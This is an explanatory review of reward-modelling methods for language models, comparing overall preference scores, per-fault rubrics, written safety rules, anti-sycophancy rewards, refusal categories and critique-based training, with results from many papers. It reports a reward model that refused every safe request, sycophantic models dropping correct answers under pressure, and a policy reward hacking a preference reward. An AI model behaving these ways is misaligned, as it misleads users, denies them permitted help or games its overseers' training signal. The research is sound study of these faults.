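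The estimates also become more precise with more data. With 100 comparisons of each kind, the standard error is about 0.23 on the penalty for offence and 0.31 on the penalty for falsehood. With 10,000 of each, the standard errors fall to about 0.02 and 0.03. Large developers can easily collect that many comparisons for common faults, but for a fault that appears in one output in a thousand, they would need to sample about 100,000 outputs to find 100 examples.

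The calculation also assumes that raters agree about the penalties. An even split between two answers could mean that each rater chose at random, that two camps hold firm and opposite views, or that everyone found the answers incomparable and picked one because the form required it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. Asking some raters the same question twice would reveal the two camps, because each rater would repeat their answer while different raters would disagree half the time. Letting raters abstain would reveal the answers they can't compare. Neither remedy requires raters to explain their choices, so this result supports collecting better verdicts as much as collecting reasons.

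In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues tried to recover reasons from seven real preference datasets. They ran the differences between the two answers in each pair through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation down into a few recognisable features. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request", and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points.

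With about four features per pair, the regression achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. One dataset included annotators' explanations, which the method never used. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the rest.

This is decent evidence that verdicts contain many of the raters' reasons. But Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so they hardly tested whether a learner can work out that raters rejected an answer because it was false. The method also can't measure a preference for anything that never differs between the two answers in a pair. It finds features that correlate with people's choices, which may not be the reasons for them. As the researchers note, a model can learn such a feature anyway,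 so part of the identification problem remains.

### What a pretrained model can guess

A language model trains on a huge amount of text before anyone rates its answers, so it doesn't have to learn from the ratings what a falsehood or an insult is. *SparseRM* (2025) examined Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, for internal features that predict which answers people prefer on a test of truthfulness. Four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct, and one had the label "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature for privacy, respect and responsible communication. A model with such features only has to learn which of them predict the ratings.

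The complaint about lost information is much weaker if the model can recognise both faults. Of the 60 outputs rejected in the earlier example, 50 had only one fault, so the model can infer why each of those was rejected. Those 50 also show that either fault alone is enough for a rejection, so little is left to learn about the ten that had both.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts separate scoring directions from 550,000 preference pairs without labels for individual qualities. With a small reward model, the best direction for humour picked the right answer 96.4% of the time, against 69.0% for a single score trained on the same pairs. The gap was smaller with a larger model, at 95.2% against 89.3%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried 100 directions and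 used labelled test examples to find the best one for each quality.

The method also looks for the ways in which paired answers differ most, and it gives almost the same result if the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. The directions therefore come mainly from what the model had already learned rather than from the verdicts. This supports the idea that models have the relevant concepts, but someone still had to supply labels to find out which direction was humour.

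In one direct test, a reward model did worse when it was trained to write reasons for its choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which annotators chose between two answers and explained why. The researchers trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write a justification before picking the better answer, and another to give only the choice. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, the version with justifications scored 88.1 and the version without them scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can work out for itself why one answer is better, and does this more effectively than it learns from people's explanations.

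The result is weaker evidence against using reasons than the overall scores suggest. The version with justifications scored higher on difficult chat comparisons (82.2 against 80.0), which were the closest to its training data. It fell behind mostly on mathematics and code. The training set had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations, and Wang and colleagues say that a larger or more structured one could lead to a different conclusion.

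A more basic weakness of relying on the model's guess is that a model can have a concept of falsehood without knowing which statements are false. If it writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 because it has learned the wrong date, its features for untrue remarks may not respond to that sentence. If they don't, the model can detect only irrelevant causes for the rejection, such as the friendly tone. A note reading "wrong year" would help most in this case. When the model can detect several faults, its guess depends on what it learned earlier, which is one reason identical training data can teach different values.

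### Someone has to rank the answers

A chatbot usually has to send one answer. If one candidate is accurate but blunt and another is tactful but vague, choosing between them ranks them, even if nobody has written down their faults. Scoring each quality separately doesn't remove this choice, and if a developer adds up the scores before training, the model is still trained on a single reward.

Raters who judge whole answers weigh different qualities against each other case by case. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 annotators who compared pairs of research reports, considering four dimensions of quality. The instructions gave no fixed weights because the researchers wanted to capture how people weigh the dimensions for different questions. A person judging a whole answer can also object to a fault that nobody thought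 to list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that favours rubrics, cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria will completely miss some possible true reward. The survey uses this proof to argue against scalar rewards, but it applies at least as well to fixed rubrics.

A developer who needs a ranking can still keep the reasons behind it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can calculate a preference from judgements on each criterion, but can't work backwards from the preference to the criteria. However, the calculated preference may not be the one a person would have expressed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness before comparing them. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one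 of them in 45.5% of cases. Ratings and overall preferences therefore each contain information that the other lacks, which is a reason to collect both. The extra work can be small. The annotators who compared research reports spent 10 to 15 minutes on each task, and explaining each choice added only one to three sentences of writing.

### How overall preferences have performed

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference to compare ratings and preferences fairly. They had annotators rate the same pairs of answers on five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and also choose the better answer in each pair, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They then trained reward models, all starting from the same Llama model, on different parts of the data.

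| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Which answer was better | 91.5 |
| Which answer was better, and by how much | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then which answer was better and by how much | 93.7 |

The helpfulness rating comes close to an overall verdict, since differences in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the annotators' preferences. Adding the other four attributes didn't improve the overall score. With 2,985 test tasks, gaps of half a point could easily be chance, so the scores of 92.4, 92.7 and 93.0 are practically tied. Using the size of the preference helped only when the researchers gave clear-cut pairs more weight in training. Requiring a wider gap in score for those pairs, as Meta had done for Llama 2, left the result at 91.5.

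These results are from 2024, and a good RewardBench score doesn't show how a reward model holds up when a policy trains against it and begins to exploit its weaknesses. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models both on RewardBench and under that kind of training. In one comparison, a small reward model trained on preferences scored 64.2 on RewardBench, and one trained only on attribute ratings scored 55.8. Their training data differed, so the gap doesn't show that preferences are better in principle, but it does reflect that preferences are easier to collect in bulk. A model trained on both together scored 71.0 using only its overall preference score.

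The researchers then trained policies with these reward models and used a larger one as an independent judge. With the preference-only reward, the reward kept rising while the judge's scores rose slowly and then fell, a typical sign of reward hacking. With the jointly trained reward, the judge's scores kept rising. Training the policy on the overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. The attribute ratings had evidently improved the reward model itself, and one number was enough to pass that benefit to the policy. But the judge had also learned from overall preferences, so it might have missed faults that such preferences tend to miss.

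Single-score reward models are still the standard in RLHF, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026). *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that they dominate RewardBench and a similar test, but calls their scores opaque and prone to bias towards superficial features. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) compares different rewards for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was tested on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. The model did better when trained on an overall preference reward alone than on the plain rubric reward alone.

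*AMARIS* (2026) reports the opposite result. It compares a rubric-based reward with a single score from the same judge model, which received the general training goal and, where available, a correct answer for reference. Policies trained on the single score did worse on all seven benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, with the largest gap on a writing test. The rubrics also improved during training, so some of the advantage may come from the revisions rather than from splitting the score.

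The two results may differ because their single numbers came from different sources. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, a reward model trained on preferences produced the number, so it could draw on many earlier comparisons. In *AMARIS*, a general-purpose judge produced the number from a broad description of the goal, and a rubric gave that judge guidance it otherwise lacked.

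## Giving each fault its own score

A rubric is one way to score each kind of fault separately. The developer first decides which faults to track, such as falsehood, irrelevance and offensiveness. People then label outputs for each fault, and the developer trains one scorer per fault on those labels. A capable language model can instead score outputs from written instructions, with few or no human labels. Each scorer produces a criterion score, a number that covers only one fault, and the developer trains the policy on all of these scores.

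In the Eiffel Tower example, the friendly answer with the wrong year would get a low score for accuracy and a high one for tone. But the main systems of this kind still use a formula to combine the scores into a single reward before the update, so any benefit has to come from how the scores are produced and combined. A scorer that judges only one kind of fault may be more accurate than one that judges everything at once, and it can attach its score to the sentence that contains the fault. Developers can also change how much each fault counts without collecting new labels.

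### Marking the faults in an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of the idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained T5-large, an older Google language model, to write a paragraph answering an ambiguous factual question from supplied passages. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers. Crowd workers then read its answers to about 2,800 other questions, highlighted every faulty stretch of text and labeled each with one of three kinds of fault.

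| Fault | What the scorer judges | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Each clause | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Each sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | Any number | 0.3 |

The researchers chose these units because two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on which clause or sentence contained the fault. Workers did not check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so a clause that was both irrelevant and false was labeled only as irrelevant. Wu and colleagues left such sentences out of the fact scorer's training so that it would not learn to score them as true.

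They trained a separate reward model for each fault. During reinforcement learning with PPO, each token of an answer received this reward:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log(πθ(a_t | s_t) / π_init(a_t | s_t))

The index k runs over the three scorers, and j runs over the pieces of the answer that scorer k judges. R_k is the score for a piece, and w_k is the scorer's weight. The term 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 if token t is the last token of piece j and 0 otherwise, so each score is applied at the end of its piece. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It compares the probabilities that the current and original models give to token a_t after the preceding text s_t, and β sets its strength.

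Suppose the policy writes, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. It opened for a world's fair, and Paris also has a zoo." If the scorers judge correctly, the first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the false date, a total of −0.2. The second sentence gets 0.3 for its relevant clause, loses 0.3 for its irrelevant one, and gets 0.5 for being true, a total of +0.5. The whole answer totals +0.3 before the completeness score and the drift penalty, but the false sentence still gets a negative reward, which a single score of +0.3 at the end would not show.

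The same workers also compared four answers to each question in pairs, picking the better of each pair, and Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on those choices as a baseline. The table gives the results on the test questions. The first two columns show the shares of clauses and sentences in which the scorers detected no fault, and the third shows the average completeness score.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
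|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Fine-tuning, then one preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-tuning, then three separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The separate rewards prevented a loss of relevance that the preference reward caused, but they did not make the answers more relevant than they had been at the start. The table is also biased in their favor, because its figures come from the same scorers the policy was trained against. The human evaluation, on 200 questions, is fairer. Workers found fewer faults of both kinds in the answers from the policy with separate rewards. They judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. For overall quality, they preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%, with 45% ties. The gap in overall quality, 61 wins to 49, is too small to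 show much, but the gap in completeness, 39 to 19, is unlikely to be luck.

Some of the improvement probably came from better scorers. The completeness scorer picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the preference reward model was right in only 57.2%, not far above guessing. Workers also agreed more about particular faults than about which answer was better overall. But the preference model was weak. InstructGPT's reward models, trained on far more data, reached about 72%. With stronger reward models, Wang and colleagues saw no overall gain from rating extra attributes.

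Marking the faults in one answer took a worker about six minutes, the same time as comparing four answers. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

Wu and colleagues also removed each scorer in turn and retrained the policy, measuring the results on a separate set of development questions.

| Scorer removed | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
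| None | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance scorer, the policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Without the factuality scorer, it answered directly without using the passages and included made-up information. Without the completeness scorer, its answers were short and mostly accurate but left out relevant information. The weights help explain the copying. A true but irrelevant one-clause sentence gets 0.5 for accuracy and -0.3 for relevance, so it adds 0.2 to the total with all three scorers and 0.5 without the relevance scorer.

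These results show that each scorer limited the fault it scored, and that a developer could trace a change in behaviour to a particular scorer. They also show that the model's behaviour depends heavily on the scorers' weights. When the researchers raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter, and factuality on the test questions fell from 0.816 to 0.760, below the 0.781 achieved with the single preference reward.

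The question-answering experiment both separated the faults and placed the scores where the faults occurred, so it is hard to tell which change helped the policy. A second experiment, on toxic language, tested only the placement. Starting from GPT-2, the researchers trained one policy with a toxicity score for each whole passage and another with a score after every sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. They then generated four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. The average of these scores fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with whole-passage scores and 0.081 with sentence scores. Because toxicity was the only fault scored, this result supports locating faults but doesn't test separating them. Training a policy on three separate scores, all given at the end of the answer, would help to show how much of the benefit came from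 separating the faults.

### Written rules

Marked answers become outdated when a developer changes its policy on what the model should refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI's Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) looked for a method that a developer could update by editing text. They had seen human rankings go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. More seriously, the first model they trained on human safety rankings refused every safe request in their test.

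The researchers traced the refusals to a gap in the data. Raters had compared four answers to each request, but only a third of the sets for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, while refusals to dangerous requests ranked highly. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. This is the identification problem in a realistic setting, since "refuse dangerous requests" and "refuse" fitted most of the comparisons about equally well. The researchers fixed the worst of the problem in this baseline by adding a refusal to the bad answers for every safe request, although the comparisons still didn't include reasons.

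Their own method starts from propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each one is true. Written rules then determine which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the request. Someone asking for help with a crime should get a brief apology and a refusal, and someone asking how to harm themselves should get a more sympathetic one. Someone who wants a hateful message classified, rather than written, should get an answer. The total reward is

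R_total = R_helpful + Σ_i w_i · φ_i

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness preferences, φ_i is the grader's estimate for proposition i or for one of the broader classes such as "ideal", and w_i is its weight. There were between 18 and 23 such estimates for each type of request.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 requests. They penalised the weights whenever a better answer failed to beat a worse one by at least one point:

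loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

If an ideal refusal scored 2.0 and a preachy one scored 1.5, the loss would be 0.5, and the fitting would increase the penalty for preachiness. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human labels were for 518 answers, and the researchers used these labels to improve the grader's instructions.

Mu and colleagues report from experience that language models are better at narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than at rating an answer against a long policy. The method relies on this difference. It also needs a capable grader, since their largest model judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and their smallest only 43.8%.

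| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

These figures come from a human evaluation, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The model trained with written rules has the best F1 because it avoided most needless refusals, but the model trained on human rankings was safer. A developer who minded unsafe answers much more than needless refusals could reasonably choose human rankings. The rule-trained model's F1 lead over the model trained only on helpfulness data is also small compared with the margin of error. The differences were larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69.3% of the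 time, the model trained with rules 96.0%, and the model trained on human rankings 99.8%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores, because it also replaced human judges with an AI grader and applied the rules directly in training instead of through a reward model. A further test provides better practical evidence for separate scores. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human rankings reduced needless refusals by about 16 percentage points in a medium-sized model, without requiring any new rankings. The researchers acknowledge that writing rules for a good essay would be much harder, and suggest leaving qualities like coherence to human preferences.

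*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) extends written rules to cover helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. Two commercial language models drafted most of its rubric, which has 167 questions under 40 headings. Forty-two of the questions are yes-or-no gates, such as whether an answer avoids giving specific steps for causing harm. An answer that fails a gate scores −1 for that heading. Otherwise, its score is its lowest grade on the heading's other questions, where an A counts as 1 and an F as −1. The heading scores are averaged into one score for each of the three principles, and the reward is the lower of the harmlessness score and the mean of all three. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.3 for harmlessness would therefore get −0.3, although its mean is 0.5.

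Dineen and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whose safety training had been undone. They trained it with GRPO on 1,600 harmful requests and compared the result with the same model trained with DPO.

| Measure | QA-LIGN, 100 updates | DPO, 100 updates | DPO, 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, six standard test sets | 18.7% | 34.9% | 18.4% |
| Unsafe answers, seven sets of deliberate attacks | 51.8% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
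| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

The low rate of needless refusals is impressive, although it comes from only 200 prompts. DPO with eight times as many updates was clearly safer than QA-LIGN against deliberate attacks. Each QA-LIGN update also takes far more computation. It covers 16 requests with five attempts at each, and every attempt contains a draft and a revision, so asking all 167 questions takes 26,720 queries to the judge model.

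The revision step is a bigger problem for interpreting the results. The QA-LIGN policy writes a draft, a critique and a revision, and earns a large bonus if the revision scores higher than the draft, whereas the DPO policies answer only once. The better results could come from the second attempt, the critique or the different algorithm as much as from the 167 questions. A fairer comparison would use a policy that also drafts and revises, with the same judge giving each version one overall score.

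### Splitting one fault into several

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, combines at least two faults. A model may drop a correct answer because the user insists, or it may ignore the evidence from the start. Training it to keep its answer when challenged would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

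They built 800 groups of prompts to tell the two apart. One group asks whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. It includes a short text with evidence for the policy, another with evidence against it, and three versions of a user who supports it: a student, an economist and a Nobel laureate. The researchers first recorded an answer to each text with no user pressing a view. During training, a small model that detects agreement and contradiction compared each new answer with the recorded one for the same text.

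The reward has five terms. Pressure resistance is one minus the probability that the new answer contradicts the recorded one, and context fidelity is the probability that it agrees. Position consistency applies only when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards the policy for taking the side that the evidence supports. A penalty discourages hedging and agreement with the user's opinion. For mathematics and physics there is also a term for factual correctness. Removing each term from the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had these effects:

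| Term removed | Measure most affected | With all terms | Without this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Change in answer as pressure rises | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Context fidelity | Agreement with the recorded answer | 0.182 | 0.093 |
| Position consistency | Contrast between answers to opposite evidence | 0.421 | 0.243 |
| Agreement penalty | Hedging and agreement with the user | 0.000 | 0.287 |
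| Factual correctness | Agreement with the recorded answer | 0.182 | 0.152 |

The other measures mostly moved much less, which Mohsin and colleagues take as a sign that each term governs a separate behaviour. This separation is partly a result of the design, because the measures use much the same calculations as the rewards. Factual correctness has the same formula as context fidelity, so removing it only lowers the weight on a quantity that the reward still includes. The agreement measure is also hard to interpret, because the main text treats a high value as good, while an appendix treats it as a sign that the model is ignoring the evidence.

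An outside benchmark, SycophancyEval, provides better evidence. In one of its tests, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, a kind of pressure that the training data did not contain. Sycophancy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1. The models improved most on this test, but they still gave in more than half the time. The training did not help when users had an emotional stake in a matter of opinion, or when the model needed to challenge how a user had framed a question.

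Mohsin and colleagues argue that a scalar reward can't correct sycophancy because it gives sycophantic and accurate answers similar scores, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from. This is true of a reward that favours agreement, but a single score that penalised sycophancy would also separate the two kinds of answer. Their five terms are also added into one number before the policy is updated. Their results suggest that listing the faults separately helped them design a better reward. The evidence that five terms were necessary is much weaker, because they did not train a policy on one overall sycophancy score for comparison.

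### Criteria for each question

A fixed list of faults works well for something like refusals, where the same faults recur, but less well across everything a chatbot is asked, since a question about medicine and a request for a poem need different checks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives every prompt its own weighted criteria. The usual right-or-wrong reward for a mathematics problem is then a rubric with one criterion.

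Scoring several criteria can help when every answer to a question is wrong. In the earlier GRPO example, the policy learned nothing from eight wrong answers about the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a rubric gives 0.5 for the right year, 0.25 for discussing the right tower and 0.25 for politeness. All eight answers are polite and give the wrong year, but four discuss the Eiffel Tower and four discuss Blackpool Tower. The first four score 0.5, for an advantage of +1, and the others score 0.25, for an advantage of −1. The policy now learns to discuss the right tower. It also becomes more likely to repeat the four Eiffel Tower answers, wrong year included, because GRPO gives a positive advantage to any answer that scores above its group's average, even if the whole group is wrong. A correct answer would score 1 and outrank them, but the policy can't learn from one until it produces one.

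Rubrics can also catch faults that a check of the final answer misses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also reports that training with exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either alone. Where no exact check exists, a system called QuRL uses material from the web to write criteria for each question. Developers have also begun to use rubrics for models that handle images. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites work that uses them to build preference data for images and to train reward models.

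Most of this work extends reinforcement learning to tasks that previously had no usable automatic reward. That is an advance, but it doesn't test whether separate scores work better than a single score. *AMARIS* came closer, but its rubric gave the judge extra guidance as well as separate criteria. Having the judge read the whole rubric but give only one score would separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of separate scoring.

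### Different reasons for refusing

A refusal can be a fault or the right response, depending on the reason for it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into those where the model should not comply, for example because doing so would break the law or invade someone's privacy, and those where it cannot comply because it lacks a skill, some information or the ability to handle images.

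This difference matters for training. A model that declines to draw a picture because it can't should stop declining once it can, but it should keep declining to find a stranger's home address even if it is able to. Penalising all refusals to reduce overcaution could also make a model less honest. If a model with no web access loses points for truthfully saying it can't open a link, it may learn to invent a summary of the page.

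The researchers found 16 categories of refusal but gave up on making them mutually exclusive. If a user asks a text-only model for an explicit image, for example, the model both can't and shouldn't produce it. They collected 8,650 refusals from public training datasets, and one annotator checked and corrected an AI's suggested labels for each. About 27% of the refusals needed more than one label.

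Four people then labelled 501 of the refusals independently. At least three of them chose the same category in 70% of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each annotator's agreement with the majority was between 0.50 and 0.61. The sample deliberately included many unusual cases, so typical refusals may be easier to classify. But many of the refusals gave no reason, which would cause disagreement in any sample. The annotators had to guess the reason from the request, and a model that learns from these examples has to do the same.

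The forum post *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* suggests training a model to write a special marker before every refusal, which software would remove before the user saw the reply. The probability the model gives the marker would measure how close it is to refusing. The post also suggests using two different markers to show the reason for a refusal. One would be for refusals that are mostly a matter of politeness, such as declining to tell a racist joke, and the other for refusals that prevent serious harm, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb. The system would refuse if the politeness marker had a probability above 50% or the serious-harm marker had one above 1%.

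The two thresholds reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the model gives the relevant marker a probability of 5%, the system would tell the joke but withhold the bomb instructions. No single threshold can do both. A threshold of 1% would block many harmless jokes, and one of 50% would let through a request that the model rated 40% likely to be dangerous. The post acknowledges that anyone with full access to the model could suppress the markers and switch off the refusals. It proposes training the model to refuse in the most important cases even without a marker.

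In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used a similar scheme to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 refusals, each beginning with a marker, and ordinary answers beginning with a different one. In one version, each of five categories of refusal had its own marker. The categories included unsafe requests, incomplete questions and requests the model lacks the means to carry out. Suppressing one category's marker lowered refusals in that category, so a developer could adjust each kind separately without retraining. Models trained with markers were also more accurate about when to refuse, even before anyone adjusted a threshold.

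One of their examples shows why a single control for all refusals is risky. A user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells. At a low threshold, the model produces the refusal marker and corrects the mistake. At a high threshold, it answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1952. A developer who raised the threshold to make the model less prudish would also have made it less truthful. Separate markers for unsafe requests and unanswerable questions avoid this trade-off. However, one of the five categories covers all unsafe requests, so the experiment did not test the forum post's distinction between rudeness and serious harm.

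## Giving the reason in words

Any fixed list of faults, including a rubric, will leave some out. A rater who writes a critique, which is feedback in words, doesn't need a list. For the friendly Eiffel Tower answer, the rater could write, "Clear and pleasant, but the tower opened in 1889, not 1899." The rater has then recorded what was good and shown what the fault is, where it is and how to fix it. If the answer had been correct but in Latin, the rater could have objected to the Latin, even though no sensible rubric for the question would mention it.

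*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online shopping. A customer reads fantasy novels. One system recommends finance books, and another recommends fantasy novels the customer has already read. Both get the same low reward, but the first system should switch to fantasy, while the second should stay with fantasy and recommend new titles. Separate scores for relevance and novelty would also distinguish these failures, so the better argument for written critiques is that they can identify faults nobody listed in advance and suggest how to fix them.

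### From a critique to a changed model

Reinforcement learning multiplies each update by a number, and a sentence isn't a number. Developers have four main ways around this:

- The model revises its answer in the light of the critique, and the developer trains it to give the revised answer straight away.
- The developer puts the critique in the prompt and trains the model to write the answer that earned it. Users can later put praise in the prompt instead.
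- Software uses the critique to find the faulty words, and training makes those words less likely.
- The model revises its failed answers during reinforcement learning, and successful revisions join the attempts it learns from.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders such methods by how much of the critique they keep in training. Early work trained models on revised answers without the critique, so a model would learn to write "1889" without seeing any objection to "1899". Later work kept the critique in the prompt so that models could learn how criticism leads to correction. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) goes back to dropping it because the model has to do well on its first attempt, before anyone has criticised it.

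If one of these methods works, the improvement may come from knowing the fault, seeing the repair, receiving knowledge from a stronger model that wrote the critique, or simply having a second attempt. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a good set of controls, in which the model revises its answer after no critique, a generic request to improve, a critique of some other answer, or the right critique. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses three kinds of critique: the word "incorrect" alone, the same word with the right answer added, and a step-by-step assessment. If adding the right answer helped as much as the assessment did, the explanation would add little. Most experiments include only some of these controls.

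### Finding the faulty words

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, introduced Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), which uses a critique to decide which words to penalise. It relies on the fact that a language model usually gives a mistake a higher probability if the prompt already mentions that mistake. Suppose the answer is "The tower opened in 1899" and the critique is "The year is wrong". The software calculates each word's probability twice, once after the true critique and once after false praise such as "The answer is accurate". It flags a word if

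p(y_t | y_<t, x, j⁻) > λ · p(y_t | y_<t, x, j⁺)

Here x is the question, y_t is the word (strictly, the token), y_<t is the text before it, j⁻ is the critique and j⁺ is the false praise. The threshold λ controls how readily the software flags words. Suppose λ is 1.2 and "1899" has a probability of 0.6 after the critique and 0.2 after the praise. The software flags it because 0.6 is more than 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. If "opened" has a probability of 0.9 both times, the software doesn't flag it, because 0.9 is less than 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08.

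Training then treats the two groups of words differently:

loss for an unflagged word = −log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

loss for a flagged word = −α · p(y_t | y_<t, x, j⁻)^γ · log(1 − p(y_t | y_<t, x))

The model learns unflagged words by ordinary imitation. The loss for flagged words shrinks as they become less likely. Before weighting, it falls from 0.92 to 0.11 as the probability of "1899" falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The constants α and γ set the size of the penalty, which is larger for words that fit the critique well. A further term trains the model to write the bad answer when the critique is in the prompt, and to write good answers without one.

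The method depends on the model connecting the critique with the right word. If the model has learned 1899 as the true date, praise will make "1899" more likely, and the critique "The year is wrong" may make it less likely, so the software could miss the error. A critique that quotes the wrong date would probably prevent this.

Xu and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the base model and Meta's chat model, on 1,317 critiques from an existing dataset. The base model had not been trained as an assistant. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. GPT-4 judged each answer against one from an older OpenAI model.

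| Training on the critiques | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 81.09 |
| Write the answer, then predict the critique | 7.11 | 33.21 |
| Write the answer with the critique in the prompt | 10.22 | 36.67 |
| Imitate revised answers | 4.01 | 79.31 |
| Prefer revised answers to the originals (DPO) | 3.11 | 83.22 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 |

The jump from 1.87 to 61.06 is large for so little data, but it exaggerates the value of critiques because CUT also taught the base model to behave like an assistant, which it had not learned before. The base model was also bad at revising its own answers, which put the two methods that rely on revisions at a disadvantage. With the chat model, CUT beat the best rival by 7.5 points. On a newer and stronger model, Llama 3 8B, CUT raised the win rate only from 93.79 to 94.09.

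There is better evidence that locating the faults mattered. When the researchers penalised every word of a bad answer, training failed to converge. When they removed the part of the loss that penalises flagged words, the chat model scored 39.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 52.6% for full CUT and 45.4% before any training on critiques. CUT doesn't train on revised answers, so the benefit probably came more from finding the fault than from seeing it corrected, though some critiques may have included the right answer.

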